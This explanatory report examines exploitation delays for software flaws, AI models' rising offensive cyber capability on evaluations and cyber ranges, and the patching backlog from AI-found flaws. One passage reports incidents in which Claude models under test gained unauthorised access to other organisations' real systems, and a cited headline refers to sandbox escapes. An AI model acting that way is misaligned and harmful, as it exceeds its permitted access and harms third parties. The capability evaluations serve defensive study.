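As with patching records, long delays have had the least time to appear in data for the most recent periods. A flaw published in 2018 has had about eight years to be exploited, while one published in 2026 has had less than one. When researchers group exploited flaws by year of publication, as the Clock does, the average delay for a recent year therefore starts low and tends to rise as later exploitations are recorded.

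Researchers know which machines are still unpatched and can account for them, but they don't know which flaws attackers will eventually exploit, and most will never be exploited. A survival curve for every published flaw would level off with more than 95% unexploited, so it would have no median time to exploitation.

The Clock's method page acknowledges that this bias lowers its recent figures. Gerlach, whose company sells a tool for testing software before release, agrees but argues that the bias "can only pull a number toward zero". On this view, the 2026 average may change as more of the year's data come in, but it will stay negative.

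Four delays are enough to test the argument. Suppose that attackers exploit one flaw 20 days before publication, one five days before, one ten days after and one 400 days after. The mean is

(−20 − 5 + 10 + 400) / 4 = 96 days.

A researcher who calculates it before day 400 sees only the first three, and gets

(−20 − 5 + 10) / 3 = −5 days.

Without the missing delay, the mean turns negative and the median falls from 2.5 days to −5. Gerlach is right that a negative mean requires some negative delays, and that no later event can undo an attack that came before publication. But the mean also depends on the other flaws, and the data omit those that took longest to be exploited.

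Trimming does not help, because it removes extreme values from the delays already recorded and cannot add those still to come. A trimmed mean can also be negative even if most flaws were not exploited before publication, contrary to what Gerlach argues. Suppose that 90 flaws remain after trimming, and that attackers exploited 60 on the day of publication, 20 ten days after it and 10 thirty days before it. The mean is about −27 hours, although only one flaw in nine was exploited before publication.

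VulnCheck's figures indicate how much may be missing. In 30% of its cases from early 2026, the first evidence of exploitation came more than a year after publication. No such case can yet appear among flaws published in 2026. If those flaws eventually follow the same pattern, and the other 70% keep an average of about −1 day, the untrimmed mean will be at least 109 days. The pattern may not repeat, and some of VulnCheck's late cases are probably early attacks that were discovered late. But the possible correction is so much larger than 23 hours that the negative mean is very weak evidence that exploitation comes before publication on average.

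Rapid7's figures may have the same bias, since flaws from 2025 had less time to reach CISA's list than flaws from 2024. The mean, which is sensitive to late cases, fell by 53%, from 61.0 to 28.5 days, while the median fell by 41%. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 could also be biased in this way if its sample, like the 2023 one, consists of flaws disclosed during the year.

### How much of this is due to AI

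These sources all support the claim that attackers often exploit flaws before or soon after publication. Attackers were already doing so in 2018, when more than half of the flaws in Mandiant's sample were zero-days. The evidence does not support the more precise claim that the time to exploitation fell from years to hours, or the claim that AI caused such a fall.

The Clock's median had already fallen from 771 days to 84 by 2021, before chatbots that could write useful code were widely available, though Tom's Hardware presented the Clock's chart as a picture of AI's effects. Mandiant's average turned negative in 2024, when AI agents were still rare in attacks. Two years later, in 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first time the company had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

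Mandiant also does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and traces the vast majority to "fundamental human and systemic failures" (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). This judgement concerns how intruders succeeded, and investigators may not be able to tell whether an exploit's author had help from AI. Still, others cite Mandiant's own figure of −7 days as a sign of AI's influence. Rapid7 does attribute part of the acceleration to AI, along with the growth of a criminal market in which specialists break into networks and sell the access.

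Faster exploit-writing alone could shorten these delays only to a limited extent. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public exploit, 72% were not known to have been exploited, according to Help Net Security's account of Mandiant's study. The study found no consistent relation between the release of an exploit and the start of attacks. Attackers quickly targeted an easily exploited flaw in a WordPress payment add-on once an exploit was public. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's network security devices, despite public exploits and immediate press attention. Mandiant's analysts attributed the delay to the difficulty of making an attack work reliably against well-protected systems. AI could make more difference to flaws like Fortinet's, where skilled labour is scarce, than to those that attackers already exploit within days.

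VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication had not risen by the end of June 2026. The count should rise if AI were speeding up attacks of all kinds.

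## What AI systems can do in tests of attack skill, 2016 to 2026

Records of real attacks up to mid-2026 gave little sign that AI was making attackers faster. Over the same period, AI systems' scores in tests of attack skill rose steeply. Test results appear sooner than attack records and do not depend on a victim noticing an attack. But they show what a system can do under conditions the testers chose, usually with nobody trying to stop it.

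### Experts and early machines

In 2017 RAND published a study of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of specialists. After finding an exploitable flaw, the specialists took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit. This is a baseline for skilled people working on unpublished flaws. Exploiting a published flaw (an n-day) usually takes less work because somebody has already described the mistake, so comparing an AI system's speed on n-days with the 22 days would overstate how fast the AI is relative to the specialists.

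In August 2016, DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, the first large hacking contest for machines working without people. Seven computers had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them in their rivals' copies and patch their own. The programs ran on a simplified operating system that DARPA had created for the contest, which made the task much easier than attacking Windows. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last.

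DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, tested AI systems on real open-source code with planted flaws. The systems found 77% of these flaws and patched 61%. Such percentages can't be calculated for ordinary software, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. But planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that programmers have overlooked for years, and the contest rewarded finding and repairing flaws, not breaking into a network.

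### How long a task AI can complete

Scores from contests with different tasks cannot be combined to show a trend. Researchers therefore estimate a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI model can complete with a given probability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. It would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the test. The model itself might need more or less time.

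If the horizon doubles every d months, a horizon of H₀ grows after m months to

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/d).

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used the same approach with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table also includes a figure for software engineering, which AISI calculated from the results of METR, a research non-profit.

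| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

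The estimates for the period since 2024 agree fairly well, considering that the groups used different tasks. Leaving out any single model moves AISI's figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The horizons are less comparable. Lyptus found that two leading models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, could do tasks of about three hours at 50% reliability, but a model's horizon is always longer at 50% than at 80%.

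AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. By spring 2026 even these were too short. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Both models were well above the earlier trend, but tasks that a model always completes cannot be used to measure how far above.

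AISI made the test harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulations, and it thinks performance would have kept improving with more.

### Breaking into simulated networks

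The larger simulations, called cyber ranges, are artificial company networks in which the model has to get from a starting point to a goal such as control of the whole network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's April results, describes a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, though on average it completed 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

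By the end of the year AISI had moved on to a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Defences | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | weak, nobody watching | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | weak, nobody watching | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
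| The Last Ones | weak, nobody watching | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | weak, nobody watching | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | hardened, nobody watching | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | hardened, nobody watching | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | hardened, nobody watching | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, a difference as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would still have occurred by chance more than a third of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 in an earlier round of testing, and its difference from the Mythos Preview results could also be due to chance. The later version's success on Cooling Tower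 is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that range before.

The Zero Energy results are too lopsided to be luck. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many of the practices that security advisers recommend and, unlike The Last Ones, has no route put there by its designers for the model to find. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

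A typical successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released less than eleven weeks earlier, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so it counts as neither a success nor a failure. The dollar figures leave out the human work of preparing the test, but they are so low that cost would hardly deter a criminal with access to the model.

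Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start. The times may therefore be shorter than they would have been on a correctly configured network. AISI also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse harmful requests. The NCSC nonetheless responded to the result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

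GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts, which implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on that network. The attempts show that it can break into Zero Energy reliably, but they provide much less evidence about what share of other well-built networks it could break into.

The jump from no successes to complete success also makes the underlying improvement look more sudden than it may have been. An attempt on a range counts as a success only if the model completes every step. On a range with 32 independent steps and no retries, a model that completes each step 90% of the time would finish 3% of its attempts, and one that completes each step 98% of the time would finish 52%. Real models can retry a step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how one generation of models can fail a test that the next passes easily.

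### Exploits for real software

Tests on real products show a more gradual rise. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a set of challenges, called FrontierCyber, that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
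| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for AI. In a second Irregular test, which requires a model to plan a complete attack and recover from failures, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's score on several of these measures, while on Zero Energy the score rose from zero to the maximum.

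The most relevant test for the gap between a patch's release and its installation is whether a model can write exploits for newly disclosed flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, but 39.0% on a version with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model's training data may have included material about them. The 39.0% score is more informative here because an attacker trying to act before a patch is installed has to exploit a new flaw. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* also gives this figure.

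OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at release, concludes that the model can exploit previously unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". Irregular's results are compatible with this even though some targets in the elite challenges held, because "many" does not mean all. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November, and AISI considers that its own results support both ratings.

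Anthropic's documents show a similar trend but give fewer comparable figures. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of the company's system card for Mythos Preview, says that the model reached the top of nearly every existing cyber test and could find unknown flaws and write working exploits with little human direction. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 equalled or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it is better still at finding flaws. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show how Mythos 5.2 compares with GPT-6.2 Astra.

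Both companies benefit commercially when customers think their models are powerful, but AISI's results come from a government body with no model to sell. Some critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is evidence against Mythos Preview being unique but not against it being dangerous, and if anything a second company reaching the same level so quickly is a reason for more concern.

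### What the tests leave out

None of AISI's ranges had live defenders. Digital Watch notes that the earlier ranges also had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model could therefore keep trying different actions without having to avoid detection. On a real network, each failed attempt may prompt someone to disconnect the affected machine.

An exercise by CISA shows how much alert staff can matter. In 2026 the agency's red team, which attacks organisations with their permission, tested a water company and a government services body at the same time. Staff at the water company noticed the intrusion and disconnected the affected machines within 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). Nobody responded at the government body, because thousands of false alarms had buried the real ones. Even GPT-6.2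 Astra's quickest attempt on Zero Energy took 318 minutes, so a team as alert as the water company's would have had many chances to intervene.

The accounts differ on what the quick response achieved. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the water company stopped the red team from going further. IntelFusions writes that the red team took over both organisations' Windows networks and reached their most sensitive systems. Both could be right if the exercise continued after the first machines were offline. The attackers were people, and two organisations are too few to show how often defenders notice an intrusion.

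Tests can also make AI look weaker than it would be in the field. Zero Energy was a new network with modern controls and no neglected systems. Many real networks contain old equipment and forgotten software, such as the copies of MSDE that Slammer infected, and a model needs only one way in. Outside a test, it can also choose among thousands of organisations and give up on the difficult ones, whereas in a test it has to attack the network it is given.

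Direct evidence that test skill carries over to real systems came from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers mistakenly connected Claude models to the open internet. The models, which had been told they were in a simulation, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, and the fourth in a set the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The incidents show that models can break into real systems, but they don't show how often an attempt would succeed. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a success rate, because all but 9.2 million of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

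Some early doubts about AI attack skill are out of date. In spring 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that GPT-5.5 could find flaws and write exploits but still struggled with the decisions that hacking involves. Within months, GPT-6 Astra made enough of those decisions correctly to get through a hardened network unaided.

### How soon ordinary attackers get the same skill

Most attackers cannot use the strongest models in the way AISI did. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Fable is open to anyone and has safeguards against misuse, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI also places fewer restrictions on vetted users. In August it offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted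 new model* (2026). When it launched GPT-6 Astra, it blocked exploit-writing for ordinary users. The specialised model introduced in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* is available through the same vetting programme.

These restrictions give defenders a head start only until a freely downloadable model reaches the same level. The developer of such an "open-weight" model cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. Attackers would therefore have to wait for access at most about as long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Some will get it sooner, and a speaker quoted by Axios expected hostile groups to use stolen login details or to train open models for attacks at low cost.

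The most specific estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from Lyptus. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of Lyptus's research, reports that one open-weight model was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Lyptus also found that the length of tasks AI models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. That is not a large difference for an attacker, who can divide a task into parts or supply some of the skill personally.

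Counting 5.7 months from each announcement gives approximate dates for open-weight models to catch up:

| Closed model | Announced | Open-weight equivalent, if the delay is 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | late September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | late February 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | early May 2027 |

The delay may have grown since Lyptus measured it, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then advanced the frontier faster than the trend. Open-weight models can also do better on tests than in unfamiliar situations, which would make the practical delay longer, but a few weeks of extra training on attack tasks could shorten it. About six months is the best estimate, though three months or a year would not be surprising. Running open-weight models on The Last Ones would be a good check on this estimate, since the first date in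 the table has passed.

Criminals who already make money with stolen passwords may be slow to change their methods, even when they have access to AI models. But the print-server campaign that Ezra and Zhang described shows that some attackers had begun to use open-weight models by late summer 2026.

### From a test score to days of lag

Subtracting the hours that AI now needs from RAND's 22 days gives roughly three weeks, but treating that difference as time defenders have lost requires several assumptions.

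Suppose that attackers start work on an exploit the moment a patch comes out and attack as soon as they finish. Suppose also that half of the remaining unpatched machines are patched every 30 days. If the exploit takes 22 days to write, 60% of machines would still be exposed when the attack begins. If AI cut that time to one day, 98% would still be exposed.

The effect is smaller if attackers also wait for other reasons. A test of exploit-writing measures only the time needed to write the exploit, not the rest of the delay before an attack, which includes building the attack and deciding to launch it. If the rest of the delay is 60 days, cutting the exploit-writing time from 22 days to one raises the exposed share from 15% to 24%. For Blaster, Conficker and WannaCry, the rest of the delay was more than two weeks. AI could also shorten this part by doing more of the work of an attack, but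 an exploit-writing test doesn't measure by how much.

A success rate is even harder to convert into time. GPT-6 Astra's 39% on recent flaws could mean that each attempt on any flaw has a 39% chance of success. At least one of five independent attempts would then succeed 92% of the time, so an attacker could exploit nearly every flaw within a few days by retrying. It could also mean that the model always succeeds on 39% of the flaws and never on the others, in which case retrying would not help. The truth is probably between the two, and locating it would require repeated attempts on each flaw.

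Extrapolating from task length predicts progress no better. An expert who works eight hours a day, five days a week, puts about 126 hours into 22 calendar days. If Lyptus's three-hour horizon from early 2026 doubled every 5.7 months, it would reach 126 hours in about late summer 2028. Yet by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could already find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The extrapolation fails partly because progress sped up, and partly because hours of human work only roughly measure how difficult a task is for AI.

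The six-month delay for open-weight models indicates when a skill is likely to reach ordinary attackers. It does not measure how many days they will then need for each flaw, so subtracting a patch half-life from it would be meaningless. The delay is more useful as a deadline for preparing defences. Halving the patch half-life hardly helps against attacks that arrive within a day, so organisations would do better to use the six months on defences that do not depend on the patch, such as removing old servers from the internet and making sure somebody reads the alerts.

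## AI-found flaws and the capacity to fix them

An AI model that can break into a program can also help the program's maker find its flaws first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could search their code for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic also scanned open-source software. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone confirms it, the maker writes and releases a fix, and owners install the fix.

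### From a finding to an installed patch

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source scans. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the totals for May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
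| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by owners | unknown | unknown |

A candidate is anything a model flags as a possible flaw. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six candidates. They judged 94% of the ones they reviewed to be real, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

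Maintainers can be harder to convince. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that Stenberg had published, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, six described minor ones and nine were still awaiting a decision. These results do not refute the 94%, for two reasons. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) connects the curl reports with OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that volunteer. Programmers had also already searched curl unusually thoroughly.

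The models overrate severity too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers did so for 51.3%.

Reporting adds further delay. The security firms had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings they had confirmed. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has yet to report many real flaws because it lacks the capacity. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, without outside review. Its October count of these direct reports was nearly 5,000, but it stopped counting many of them after discovering that they duplicated its own findings. Maintainers had apparently received more than a thousand reports that were redundant or that Anthropic later withdrew.

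The largest drop comes at the next stage, fixing the flaws. By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of those reported. Garrity's September analysis gives Anthropic's count of fixes as 421, so maintainers fixed three or four flaws a day in both summer and autumn. Over the same months, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day. At that rate of fixing, the 4,458 outstanding flaws would take three to four years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The actual time should be shorter, because some reports will turn out not to need a fix, as curl's did.

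Anthropic's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*, gives an average of two weeks to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. The average can only include patched flaws, so it leaves out the other 455 and can understate how long patching takes. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

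VulnCheck gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, taken from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends, which may explain why the ledger lags behind the total of 629. VulnCheck has also traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. Critics also tend to divide the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6% or 1.7%, depending on the count. That share is useful for judging the whole process, but most of the candidates never reached a maintainer, so the share of reported flaws that were fixed is a better measure of maintainers' capacity.

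Users can remain exposed after a flaw is counted as fixed. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, and warns that this count does not show how widely owners have installed the patches. When the flaw is in a program library such as wolfSSL, the makers of the billions of devices that use it must also put the new version into their own products. Even for flaws that attackers were known to be using, about 9% of the cases in Qualys's records were still open after a year.

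### Makers who search their own code

Large software makers have fixed AI-found flaws much faster than volunteers have. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also reported that customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers were fixing their own code, so they did not have to convince an outside maintainer that a flaw mattered or wait for a volunteer to have time to fix it.

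The July updates from two of the largest software makers show the same acceleration. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws, up from 309 in July 2025, and that Microsoft patched a record 622 and credited AI discovery for the surge. Google's own staff and tools found most of the flaws fixed in a recent version of Chrome. Installing one update with 622 fixes is much less work for owners than installing 622 separate updates, but a larger update contains more changes that could break something.

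Anthropic said partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, while its own open-source scans had yielded 5,500 by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Partners or reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. Five times 33,000 is more than all the verified flaws in the announcement, so that estimate is a guess about unreported discoveries. These figures don't include the number of flaws fixed. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

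AI can help write patches as well as find flaws, but so far it has been better at finding flaws. The Center for Internet Security recounts that systems in the 2025 DARPA contest found 18 real flaws besides the planted ones and produced patches for 11. A person still has to check that each patch removes the flaw and does not create another. The Hacker News cites work by the security firms 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems.

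Money may relieve some of the pressure. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and $35 million in Claude credits. The credits pay for more AI work, but the scarce resource in the figures above is the time of people who know the code. OSS Scanner could make that shortage worse, and Anthropic recommends it only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws (Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026)).

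### Whether flaws run out

If a program contains few flaws, finding them quickly lets the maker remove nearly all of them, perhaps before release. If it contains far more than anyone can find, faster discovery mainly produces more patches for owners to install and more published flaws for attackers to use. Lohn and Jackson express the difference with a power law. Let the number of flaws found per day after t days of searching be

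r(t) = ct^(−a),

where c sets the initial pace and a sets how quickly it falls. Adding up the discoveries from day 1 to day T gives

N(T) = c(1 − T^(1−a)) / (a − 1).

When a is greater than 1, the total number of flaws found approaches a limit. Lohn and Jackson use a = 3 for fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs to see what makes it crash. With that exponent, the search has found 99% of the flaws it will ever find by day 10, and a faster tool only finds the same flaws sooner. They use a = 0.4 for a group of people searching separately. The total then has no limit, and searching ten times as long finds roughly four or five times as many flaws. Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools that only work faster should help defenders, but tools that keep finding new kinds of flaws, as people do, might do more harm than good.

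Modern AI models search more like people than like fuzzers, so the less comfortable case is more relevant. Mozilla's results support this, since a new model found many flaws that its predecessor had missed. Anthropic's total of candidate flaws grew by about 3,100 between May and early September and by 11,800 in the next two months, but this can't settle the matter because its models also improved and the number of projects with reported flaws rose from 281 to 680. To measure a, researchers would have to search the same version of a program repeatedly with the same model and see how quickly they stopped finding new flaws.

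Removing one flaw from a vast supply can still help if attackers would have found that flaw. Garrity identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so different searchers do sometimes find the same flaw. VulnCheck seems to misread the 1,600 or more duplicates in the November ledger as further evidence of this. Anthropic uses "duplicate" there for two of its own findings that turned out to be the same flaw.

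### How many AI-found flaws attackers have used

In July, VulnCheck counted 126 published CVEs from more than 23,000 Glasswing findings, and attackers had exploited one of those CVEs. The number of CVEs traced to Anthropic rose to 300 in late September and 442 in November, by which point attackers had exploited two. One is in Ghost, a system for publishing websites, and the other is in Rejetto HTTP File Server. Both programs accept connections from the internet, which makes them convenient targets.

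For a broader sample, VulnCheck combined Garrity's records with those of the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and found 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that, for now, giving defenders advanced models is more likely to strengthen software than to let attackers find flaws before the software's makers do.

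The two percentages are not fully comparable. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 divided by the number published in that half-year. In 30% of those cases, the first evidence of exploitation came more than a year after publication, and few AI-found flaws are that old. Leaving out the late cases lowers the general rate to about 1.0%, so AI-found flaws may have been exploited slightly more often than others of similar age. But only 14 AI-found flaws are known to have been exploited, so chance could easily account for the difference. The 95% confidence interval for their rate is about 0.7% to 2.2%.

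Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws Anthropic found, which is also unremarkable. In early 2026 they exploited roughly 0.6% of all new flaws within a month, and at that rate 442 flaws would produce two or three cases. The low number is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's discoveries are unusually harmless, or that they are unusually dangerous, as some of the publicity around Glasswing implied.

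The result could change with time. The half-year VulnCheck studied ended on 30 June, less than three months after Glasswing began, and The Next Web dates similar projects at Microsoft and OpenAI to May. Garrity acknowledges that evidence of exploitation often appears long after disclosure. Many of the flaws were only weeks old when VulnCheck counted them, and makers had patched most of the ones in the largest products before announcing them.

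The most serious limitation, which a longer study would not remove, is that the sample consists of flaws whose finders reported them and took credit. Nearly all of those finders were defenders. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. If an investigator later discovers the attack, the flaw enters the catalogue under the investigator's name, with no record that AI found it first. The 1.3% therefore measures how often attackers used defenders' discoveries, but not how many flaws attackers discovered themselves, which is the other half of Garrity's comparison.

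The low exploitation rate might be temporary. Timothée Chauvin, a security researcher, argues that attackers exploit few flaws because they lack the time. On this view, most of the unused flaws are usable, and the rate would rise if AI did the attackers' work. Two facts fit the argument. The number of flaws exploited within a month stayed near 200 while the number published grew by 45%, as would be expected if attackers were already working at capacity. Most of the 2023 flaws that had a public exploit also went unused, so any shortage of time includes the time needed to choose victims and profit from them.

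Another explanation for both facts is that many published flaws are of little use to an attacker. They may be in obscure programs, or require access that the attacker would have to gain some other way. The Center for Internet Security cites an estimate by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, that only about 7% of the flaws published in 2026 need prompt attention. These are flaws that attackers had already exploited or that a forecasting system gave more than a 10% chance of being exploited. By that measure, the urgent workload had hardly grown. But such forecasts are based on what attackers did in the past, so they would miss a change caused by attackers suddenly having more time. FIRST also expected about 66,000 CVEs in all of 2026, but VulnCheck had counted 93,450 by 9 November.

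### How a fix alerts attackers

A patch protects those who install it, but it can also reveal the flaw it fixes. The new version of the program differs from the old one where the flaw was, so a skilled reader can often work out what the maker corrected. Owners who have not installed the patch are then in more danger than before its release, because more people know about the flaw. The maker cannot avoid this by keeping the patch secret, because then nobody could install it.

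Makers traditionally manage this risk with an embargo, during which only the finder and the maker know about the flaw. The convention, which Anthropic follows, is to publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The maintainers' backlog makes this schedule hard to keep. By July, more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed their deadline without publication, according to VulnCheck. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but withholding it leaves users unaware of a danger that somebody else may discover.

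The embargo also depends on vague information being harmless. In the case Schneier relayed, agents run by the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy had found an exploit before the public patch. Madhavapeddy warned in August 2026 that vague information was no longer harmless, and that "just the rumour of a security issue" seemed to be enough. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that discovery this fast appears incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes.

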